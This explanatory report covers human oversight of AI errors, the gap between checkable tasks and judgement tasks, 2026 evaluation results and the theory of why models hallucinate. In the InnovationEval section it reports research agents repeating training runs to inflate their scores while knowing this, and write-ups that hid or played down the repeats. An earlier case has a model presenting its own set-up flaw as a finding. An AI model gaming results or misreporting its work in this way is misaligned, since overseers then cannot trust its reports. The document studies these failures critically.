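# Human supervision of AI errors and the limits of automated qualitative judgement

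## What judgement, error and supervision mean

Human supervision of AI means that people check what an AI system produces and step in when something is wrong with it. Most of the systems people now supervise run on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of writing to produce text, including computer code, one small piece at a time. Some of these systems, called agents, also run programs, search the web or edit files until a task is finished.

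Supervision matters because capable AI systems still make mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, leading systems achieve expert-level results on standardised tests in many professional and scientific subjects, but they also produce false information and fail at some basic tasks. European Union lawmakers have responded by requiring people to oversee high-risk systems, under Article 14 of the AI Act. However, calls for human oversight typically don't specify what it should consist of, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026).

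Three questions bear on how far people should rely on automated qualitative judgement. Why do AI systems that write working software and prove theorems often choose badly when no mechanical test can settle the choice? How often do human reviewers catch errors in AI output? Could the systems find and fix those errors without human help?

### Checkable tasks and judgement tasks

Suppose a programmer has written twenty tests for a function that sorts customer records by date, and asks an AI system to write the function. The function either passes the tests or fails. This is a checkable task, meaning that a program, a proof checker or an answer key can mark the result right or wrong. Now suppose the programmer asks which of three experiments the team should run next month. The answer depends on what the team already knows, what each experiment costs, and which result would change anybody's mind.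 Qualitative judgement is deciding how good, important or fitting something is when no mechanical test settles the answer. A judgement task is one whose result someone has to assess in that way.

Researchers usually describe this distinction with the words "verifiable" and "non-verifiable". *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable when its correctness can be measured objectively against a definitive ground truth, as with a mathematical solution, and non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective, as with beauty or creativity. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also counts commonsense reasoning and ethical deliberation as non-verifiable. "Subjective" is slightly misleading, because whether a chart communicates is more than a matter of taste. Its readers either understand its point or miss it, but no program can determine which from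 the image file. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) gives a better account of open-ended tasks, in which success is ambiguous and has several dimensions, and quite different answers can be valid while each meets only part of the request. A chart that includes every data series may be hard to read, for example, while a more legible one leaves a series out, and no formula determines how much of one quality makes up for a lack of the other.

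Many real jobs mix the two kinds of task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried in 2026 to hand some of its routine work to AI systems. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic, many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The staff saw that the model had crammed in too much information for the graphic to communicate anything well. An Epoch designer with the same assignment made a clean, simple chart. A program could have checked whether the model's plotted values matched the data, but it could not have found the fault that the staff saw.

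In their second, subtler case, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the token budget, the cap on how much text each tested model could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The number of empty runs can be checked, but deciding what they meant took judgement. GPT-6 Astra presented them as a key finding about the tested models, although a flaw in its own set-up had caused them.

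Whether a system can do a task does not depend simply on whether the task is checkable or requires judgement. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. But when Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six models, including the two newest leaders, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

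People can also make a judgement task easier to check by writing down what they want. Epoch scored its models with a rubric, a written list of criteria that a grader applies one by one to an open-ended output. A rubric makes grading more orderly and easier to repeat, but it still takes judgement to choose the criteria and to decide whether a chart meets one such as "the chart makes its main point clear".

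### How developers train a language model

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage adds abilities but also introduces its own errors. The distinction just made separates the later stages from one another.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers collect text from across the internet, filter it, and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make the actual next token more probable. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes pretraining as a search for the weights that make the training text as probable as possible. According to the *International AI Safety Report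 2026*, this involves processing billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge of language and the world, which it learned only as a means of predicting text.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on comparisons because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers first train the base model to imitate good answers that people have written, then ask raters to choose between pairs of answers to the same question. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a collection of such choices. When asked who the president of South Africa is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer. From many such choices, developers train a reward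 model, a separate model that gives any answer a numerical score $r$. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, and no particular score means "good enough". In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its earlier version, because it may otherwise learn to exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

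A program can replace the reward model on tasks with checkable results. Developers give the model a mathematics problem with a known answer, the model writes out a solution, and the program compares the final line with the answer key. For code, the program runs the tests. Passing the check earns a reward, and the algorithm makes whatever led to it more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, explains that the method is appealing because a program returns the same score every time, it costs almost nothing to run, and flattery doesn't affect the score. That last advantage holds only if passing the check is the same as doing what the developer wants. The book advises making tasks checkable wherever possible, and most of its examples are tasks its author could check. Developers still need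 a reward model to score whether a response is helpful, which is the book's stock example of a question no program can answer.

In practice developers combine the two methods, and some "verifiable" rewards depend on the judgement of a model, which can be mistaken. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an openly released model, lists rule-based programs for marking logic, code and instruction following. For science and mathematics the developers used another model as the marker, because in their trials this gave results 2.0% better on average than a plain answer-matching program. For tasks without a right answer, a reward model compared each response with a fixed reference response and estimated how likely it was to be the better of the two.

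### Four kinds of error

An invented example shows how the errors differ. A town council asks an agent for a report on ten years of cycling accidents and a recommendation on where to spend a small road budget.

The agent might make a false statement. The report gives the town's population as 84,000 when the census counted 48,000.

The agent might also make an error of execution, where it attempts the right thing but does it wrongly. For example, it might write a program to count the accidents that reads day-first dates as month-first, so the total leaves out every accident after the twelfth of a month.

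The report can show poor judgement even if everything in it is correct. An experienced road engineer would send it back if it recommended repainting a junction that had three accidents last year and one the year before, but passed over a school route where accidents have risen steadily for a decade.

The agent might also misreport what it did. For example, it might write in its covering note that it checked the totals against police records when it never opened the police file.

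These errors call for different checks. Anyone with the census tables can look up the population, and a second programmer can rerun the count. A log of the files that the agent opened shows that the covering note is false. No such document exists for the junction, so somebody has to know enough about roads to see that the priorities are wrong. Real failures also tend to combine several kinds of error. In Epoch's pilot experiment, setting the token budget too low was faulty execution, and treating the empty runs as a discovery was poor judgement. It would have been misreporting if the write-up had described runs that never took place.

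### Noticing, locating, repairing

To correct an error, a person or program has to notice that something is wrong, then locate the fault, then repair it. In the council's case, an engineer notices that the accident total is less than half of what the town usually records. The roads may have become safer, a file may be missing, or the program may be at fault, so someone has to look through the code to find the misread dates. The repair is to change one line and run the program again.

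A reviewer who is good at noticing errors may be poor at locating or repairing them. A failed software test shows that there is a fault, but often not where in the code it lies. A reader can sense that an argument has gone wrong without being able to say where. With poor judgement, noticing is often the hardest step, because the report on the junction looks exactly like a good report. Repair can take the most work, since a wrong choice of experiment may mean starting again. Any claim that people or machines "can correct" AI errors therefore needs to specify which of the three steps they carried out and what they had already been told, since someone who knows that an answer is wrong doesn't have to notice the error.

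### Where the supervisor stands

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system, and intervening when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it, to make harm less likely and less severe. People can do this from three positions, which differ in what happens if they do nothing.

In the first arrangement, which engineers call a human in the loop, a person has to approve or correct each output before it takes effect. For example, machine-translated leaflets might not go out until an editor has signed off each one. In the second, a person watches the system at work and intervenes when necessary, as an operator might with a dozen automated customer-service conversations on a screen. The conversations continue even when the operator isn't watching. In the third, a person reviews totals afterwards, such as error counts by month, complaints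 by region or refusals by type of applicant. Every output has taken effect by then, so this review can only prevent future harm, but it can reveal a pattern that no single case shows, such as a lending system turning down one group far more often than another.

The framework of Gaube and colleagues puts the first two under real-time oversight and the third under systemic oversight, and adds a compliance layer for enforcing laws and contracts. Their example is a hospital that uses AI to read head scans. A radiologist corrects the report on one patient, while someone else monitors the system's accuracy over many patients and has it retrained if accuracy declines. One person can hold several of these roles.

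A person in any of these positions may not be able to do much. Supervisors need the relevant information in time, and they must be able to notice the important signs and interpret them correctly, despite habits such as automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. They also need the authority and practical means to act. Gaube and colleagues warn that without these, the arrangement can create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for harm without having the power to prevent it.

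### Catch rate and false alarm rate

Psychologists call monitoring a signal detection task. The supervisor looks for signs of trouble among many cases, most of them harmless, and decides when the evidence is strong enough to act. Two numbers describe how well any reviewer, human or machine, does this. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags as wrong, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs flagged as wrong. If a system produces 1,000 outputs, 80 of them wrong, and a reviewer flags 56 of the wrong ones and 92 of the correct ones, the catch rate is 70% (56 of 80) and the false alarm rate is 10% (92 of 920).

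| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Correct outputs | 92 | 828 | 920 |
| All outputs | 148 | 852 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is 56 out of 80, or 70%, and the false alarm rate is 92 out of 920, or 10%. Of the 852 outputs that pass, 24 are still wrong, which is 2.8%, compared with 8% before the review. But for 92 of the 148 flags, more than six in ten, somebody looks for a fault that does not exist.

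Neither rate means much without the other, because a reviewer who flags everything catches every error but doesn't separate errors from correct outputs. The value of a flag also depends on how common errors are. If the system improved until only 8 outputs in 1,000 were wrong, and the reviewer's two rates stayed the same, only about one flag in nineteen would point to a real error.

This arithmetic requires knowing which 80 outputs were wrong. An answer key identifies them on a checkable task, but a judgement task relies on other people's verdicts, and two competent editors can disagree about whether a chart is too crowded. A reviewer who "misses" an error on a judgement task may not have seen it, or may have seen it and thought it acceptable.

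## How current systems perform on work that needs judgement

METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, keeps the best-known record of progress on checkable tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new and harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

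Models still mostly fall short of professionals on work that needs judgement, but there are important exceptions. In two studies from October 2026, AI systems beat experts at choosing experiments and at diagnosing patients.

### METR's time horizons and judgement tasks

To calculate a time horizon, METR records how long skilled people take over each of a large set of tasks, then has a model attempt the same tasks. The usual method fits a curve in which the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises:

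$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $b$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the model succeeds half the time. If $b$ were 0.7, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would complete about 80% of tasks that take a person just under seven hours. A model with a long horizon can therefore still fail many shorter tasks.

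The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

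METR added tasks that require judgement for the November update. In one, models designed new evaluations (tests of AI ability), and METR's researchers scored the designs. Press accounts of the results are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI designs useful. But it also describes Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, where models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that no design was good enough for METR to use.

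Both statements could be true if the bar marks a minimum level of competence, since a research group turns down many competent proposals. However, neither article explains how high the bar is. The best designs seem to have become respectable, but that doesn't seem to be enough to conclude that METR could hand this work over.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments probably come from a dataset of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) also used when it tested Opus 5.5 in September. The answer key in such a dataset consists of people's ratings, so a model can lose marks by disagreeing with a rater who was wrong.

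METR had seen poor judgement in earlier tests too. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, the same model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR (2026) judged its successor, Mythos 5.2, to be a substantial step up on verifiable tasks. For this judgement, METR relied heavily on a contest, scored by time, to train a small language model as fast as possible on a limited budget. METR was uncertain but still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

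METR has only a few judgement tasks, as Faisal notes, and most of the human completion times in its new set are estimates. The results are therefore much more reliable on which of the two kinds of work systems do better than on how large the difference is.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In October, Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI tested six leading models on work that Epoch's staff do, in five categories that included graphic design and planning research projects. They scored the results by the standards they apply to employees, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand over the task. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

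A model that scores 65% may have met the easy criteria and missed the hard ones, so it is not necessarily two thirds of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments somebody could run. The models were generally better at coding and data analysis than at picking up a pattern from examples or deciding what mattered.

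GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment, which set the token budget too low, shows how one bad decision can spoil otherwise sound work. Many models reason at length before they answer, so a run that exhausts its budget midway contains no answer, even if the model was on course to get the question right. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly when it has room to finish. If the budget cuts off 22% of its runs at random and the experimenter counts those as wrong, its score falls to about 62%. In practice, the models that reason at greatest length would lose the most runs, and a reader would mistake them for the weakest.

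GPT-6 Astra noticed the blank runs but attributed them to the wrong cause. A researcher who saw that many in a pilot would suspect the set-up, since pilots are meant to expose faults in it. Checking whether the blank runs had stopped exactly at the cap would take minutes, and repeating a few with a higher cap would not take much longer. Any model that can write the code for such an experiment can carry out both checks.

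Epoch could now check for this mistake with a rule that flags every run that ends at the cap. But someone has to think of the rule first, and it wouldn't catch a different mistake in the next experiment.

In the November repeat, which Hong also graded by hand, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On the research tasks, models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

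These tests all come from Epoch, a small organisation with strong views about charts, and another employer might be less demanding. But Epoch is the customer for this work, and the customer's verdict is what counts for most judgement tasks. The 17-point difference between two models that tie on benchmarks is more worrying for anyone choosing a system, because it means benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much correction the work will need.

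### Doing original research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, InnovationEval, also from Epoch. It tests whether an AI agent can invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the agent had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its mistakes. Epoch gave two agents 3,000 hours of GPU time each, cut them off from the internet, and told them to beat a strong existing method. The agents had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

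Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gain. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods, but its version made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains that broke the terms of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both agents reported more than they had achieved. When they ran out of progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Training involves chance, so scores vary even when the method doesn't change. If they vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about one and a half points above the average, and reporting only that run will make it look like an improvement. Both agents recognised in their working that the repeats would inflate the results. Fable 5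 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model partway through training). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their mechanisms in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work the mechanisms came from or how little effect they had.

Someone who read only the write-ups would have thought the agents had succeeded. Epoch's staff had to check every result, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the research.

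The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of newer models, which did better but still failed to match its result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reconstruction of SDPO that it didn't credit. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several discouraging experiments. Fable 5 fell short of the published result even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. A lack of ideas can't be the whole problem, because models with access to the idea still had trouble making it work.

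InnovationEval has a weakness as a comparison with people. SDPO worked well enough for its inventors to publish it, and Epoch didn't measure how many human teams would find anything as good with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet. Perhaps most would fail. The test also covers only one invention so far. It does establish that the agents misjudged, or misdescribed, the value of what they had.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had reported a similar result in July. Their agents did all the engineering on two research questions whose answers had not been published, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, but because the answers were unpublished, the agents could not have remembered them.

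OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

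If performance depended only on how easily work can be checked, we would expect a different pattern. Inference code can be tested for crashes and speed, while watching a training run requires judging whether an odd-looking curve is a problem. The tasks probably differ in difficulty for other reasons, such as how much existing code an agent has to understand before it changes anything.

OpenAI announced in the September instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

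### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built it with Scale Labs. The 240 projects come from the freelance platform Upwork, and the freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*). Most involve visual or audio work, such as a product animation, a floor plan or a musical arrangement. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good.

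When the index came out, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects, or six of the 240. In the latest results, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 passed 15.8%, or about 38 projects. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 passed 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3%. None of these is the newest model from its developer, so the best current pass rate is probably higher.

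One commission asked for a redesigned bathroom, with a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude, untextured shape, as the client would have seen on opening the file. On a different job, Fable 5 made a 3D engagement ring that looked much better than earlier attempts, but a jeweller would have noticed that the prongs holding the stone were crude.

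The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% partly reflects more favourable test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the original tests imposed a one-hour limit and supplied little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety now allows up to 24 hours, installs more than 30 professional applications, and adds a separate critic agent that reviews each piece of work before submission. The newer models are better, but the difference between the two percentages doesn't measure how much better.

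Low scores on the Remote Labor Index don't measure judgement alone, because a model with good taste will still fail if it can't operate the design software well. Like the index, GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, relies on experts to compare AI work with a professional's. By February 2026 the best model had won or tied 74% of those comparisons, while the top score on the index was 4%. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, and they take people about seven hours, compared with 29 for the index's projects. Brand and Burnham attribute the difference in scores to the longer projects and to models' general weakness in working with images, sound and video.

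GDPval is therefore a counterexample to the idea that AI does badly whenever people judge the quality of its work. However, the instructions and attached files for its tasks contain what the worker needs, so nobody has to find out what the client wants or notice that a crucial document is missing. Brand and Burnham conclude that AI systems with high scores would change these jobs rather than replace them, with people spending more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

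The Remote Labor Index also shows that METR's time horizon measure carries over poorly to other work. The measure depends on tasks that take people longer being harder for AI, but success on the index doesn't fall as human time rises. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they can't transcribe music that a skilled musician would write down quickly.

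### Tests where AI did better than experts

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure skill at choosing experiments in *TasteVal*, published in October. They gave AI systems and 24 recruited experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. Participants designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone so that programming skill gave no advantage. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each task. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Matches Best Human Baseline Using About 43% of Resources* (2026) expresses the same result as the share of resources used, and describes TasteVal as a narrow test of how systems choose experiments.

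The result is impressive because the comparison is with the best expert attempt on each task, not the average one. It also contradicts the unqualified claim that AI can't judge what is worth trying. But this kind of efficiency figure requires a score that the experiments try to improve, and each experiment helps the planner decide what to do next. Nobody in the test had to decide whether the research question was worth asking, which is closer to the judgement METR's staff were looking for in the evaluation designs.

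TasteVal is harder to reconcile with InnovationEval, since both involve choosing experiments in machine learning. Two differences probably matter. In TasteVal, a fixed coding agent did the building work for the participants, and Epoch found that building was a serious obstacle even for models that knew the method. TasteVal also compares people and models on the same tasks under the same conditions, while InnovationEval compares an agent's attempt with one of the successes of an entire research field. TasteVal is the better evidence on the narrow question of whether models choose experiments as well as individual experts do.

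Diagnosis is another form of judgement at which AI has beaten trained people. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which the company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases. They asked questions and ordered tests before making a diagnosis, as doctors do in practice, instead of receiving all the facts at once. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

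Choosing tests takes judgement, because a doctor who orders the wrong ones may never see the fact that matters. But the final diagnosis can be checked, because each simulated case has a known answer. The study also leaves out parts of the job that would have been harder to score, such as deciding how much treatment a frail patient would want. Generalists don't normally face the journal's hardest cases without a specialist to call. The lead on the emergency cases is smaller but is better evidence about ordinary medicine. A gap of 33 points is too large to attribute to an unfair choice of comparison group.

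### Whether feedback explains the difference

The most common explanation for the uneven results is that AI does well where it gets clear, fast feedback. Automatic rewards are hard to extend to a skill such as choosing a good research direction, because it might take a year to find out whether the choice was right. The pace of progress fits this account. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures on which progress sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can verify the answer. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that can't be checked this way.

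But several results don't fit. Epoch found no acceleration on a fourth measure in the same analysis, WeirdML V2, which tests models on writing machine-learning code for unusual problems and is scored automatically. Epoch had only about a year of data from before the newer models, so it might have missed a change. It suggests this is because developers hadn't concentrated on training models to work without outside tools. If that is right, an automatic score makes a skill easy to train, but only helps if developers decide to train it. OpenAI's agents fail at three quarters of inference coding jobs, even though such jobs provide clear feedback. InnovationEval gave its agents a number to improve, and two of them improved it by chance.

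Feedback during the task may matter as much as feedback in training. In TasteVal and the Microsoft study, each step produced a result that narrowed the possibilities, as when a blood test rules out a disease or a failed experiment rules out a hypothesis. The model that made the crowded chart for Epoch got no result showing that the chart would confuse readers. InnovationEval falls between these cases. Its agents did get results, but each one took substantial resources to get and was affected by chance, so an agent could mistake noise for progress or present it as progress.

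This account explains more of the evidence than the simpler one, but it is still a guess. Separating the effect of feedback from the difficulty of the work would require a study that kept the task the same and varied only how soon or how clearly the model learned the results of its choices. None of these studies did that. GDPval is hard to explain on either account, because its tasks give a model little indication of whether an expert will like the finished report, yet models often do well on them. Familiarity with the kind of work probably matters too, since the internet contains an enormous number of reports and very few records of how researchers chose what to work on.

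### How fast models are catching up

Almost every measure of judgement work that researchers have repeated has gone up, and some have gone up quickly.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's work tests, best average score | 65% (October 2026) | 82% (November 2026) |
| OpenAI research tasks of two to four hours, completed unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
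| Remote Labor Index, best share of projects passed | 2.5% (at release) | 15.8% (Fable 5) |
| Designing evaluations for METR | "clearly below the bar" (a year earlier) | "borderline above the bar" (Opus 5.5) |

Jaffe and Sherburn also found that efficiency at choosing experiments had doubled about every three months since December 2025, close to METR's rate for checkable tasks. In February, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his job with AI, which failed every task. He forecast that AI would no longer fail them all by the end of the decade. Epoch's best score on a related set of tasks is now 82%, so his forecast looks cautious.

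Scores on judgement work are rising, but checkable work is improving too, so judgement work may not be catching up. Faisal reports that the writer and investor Ramez Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate how long a real task their models can complete 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine for Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave roughly eleven and five hours, which are 41 and 33 times as long, and he calculated that the gap had about tripled since June. These are one analyst's figures and depend on his adjustments. But according to Newsroom America, OpenAI also found that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on the easier, more verifiable ones in METR's original set.

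Models can improve quickly at messy, real work while their performance on it falls further behind their results on tidy tasks. For someone deciding whether to check an AI system's output, how well it does the real work matters more than the size of that gap. If a system scores 82% on Epoch's rubric, a person still has to read everything it produces, and the remaining 18% may contain the criteria that are hardest to meet.

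Nobody can yet say how long that last part will take. Trends in time horizons are difficult to compare with trends in percentages, because only a time horizon can keep doubling. There are also far fewer results for evaluation design, since a researcher has to read each design and judge its quality, whereas METR can run a coding task hundreds of times and have a program count the successes. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the November update, described tasks of this kind as "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

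## Why training leaves judgement weak and errors confident

Every stage of training adjusts the model to improve a number that developers can calculate. In pretraining, the number measures how well the model predicts text. In later stages, it is a score from an answer key, a reward model or a rubric. A model can score highly without judging well or stating its doubts honestly, and each kind of score leads to its own errors. Researchers have proved or measured several of these effects, but the explanations for poor judgement remain mostly informed guesses.

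### Why true training text still produces false statements

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states confidently. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that pretraining leads to hallucinations even when every sentence in the training text is true. For the revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. All three gave wrong answers, and none said it didn't know. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

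The proof connects writing true statements with recognising them. Take all the plausible statements a model might write on a subject and divide them into $V$ valid ones and $E$ errors. Now imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Count its answer as "valid" if that probability is above $1/E$, and as "error" otherwise. Then

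$$\text{error rate when writing} \;\geq\; 2\times\text{error rate on the test} \;-\; \frac{V}{E} \;-\; \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures the model's miscalibration in a weak sense. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of the true text that does. Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could predict text better just by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down.

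A model can fail the test in two ways, and both lead to false output. If it accepts an error, it gives that error a substantial probability and will sometimes write it. If it rejects valid statements, they fall into the large group of statements to which it gives a low probability. A calibrated model gives this group about the same total probability as the group has in the true text. Most statements in the group are errors, so most of that probability goes to errors.

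Birthdays show how tight the bound can be. Suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday, so the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The model therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and fails half of the test. Doubling that error rate and subtracting $V/E$ gives 1 − 1/364, so the model must be wrong at least 99.7% of the time when it names a date. An even guess is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

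Kalai and colleagues show that for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once helps estimate how many never appear, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Capital cities appear often, and models rarely get them wrong.

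Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier form of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, separates two claims in their result: that a calibrated model must invent some facts, and that the rate at which it does so roughly equals the probability of facts missing from its training text. Neither claim applies to an uncalibrated model, such as a program that answers questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else, which never hallucinates. Pretraining explains where made-up facts come from, but not why they persist through later stages of training, when developers could train the model to admit ignorance.

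### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave a little. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

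A penalty for wrong answers changes what pays. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, for some threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability $p$ expects to gain by answering only if

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t)>(1-p)t$. The term $-pt$ appears on both sides and cancels, leaving $p>t$, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

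If the examiner wants answers only from a model that is more than 75% confident, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints this as 2.)

| Chance of being right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 |

Answering scores higher than the zero for "I don't know" in every row when there is no penalty, but only in the first two rows when the penalty is 3.

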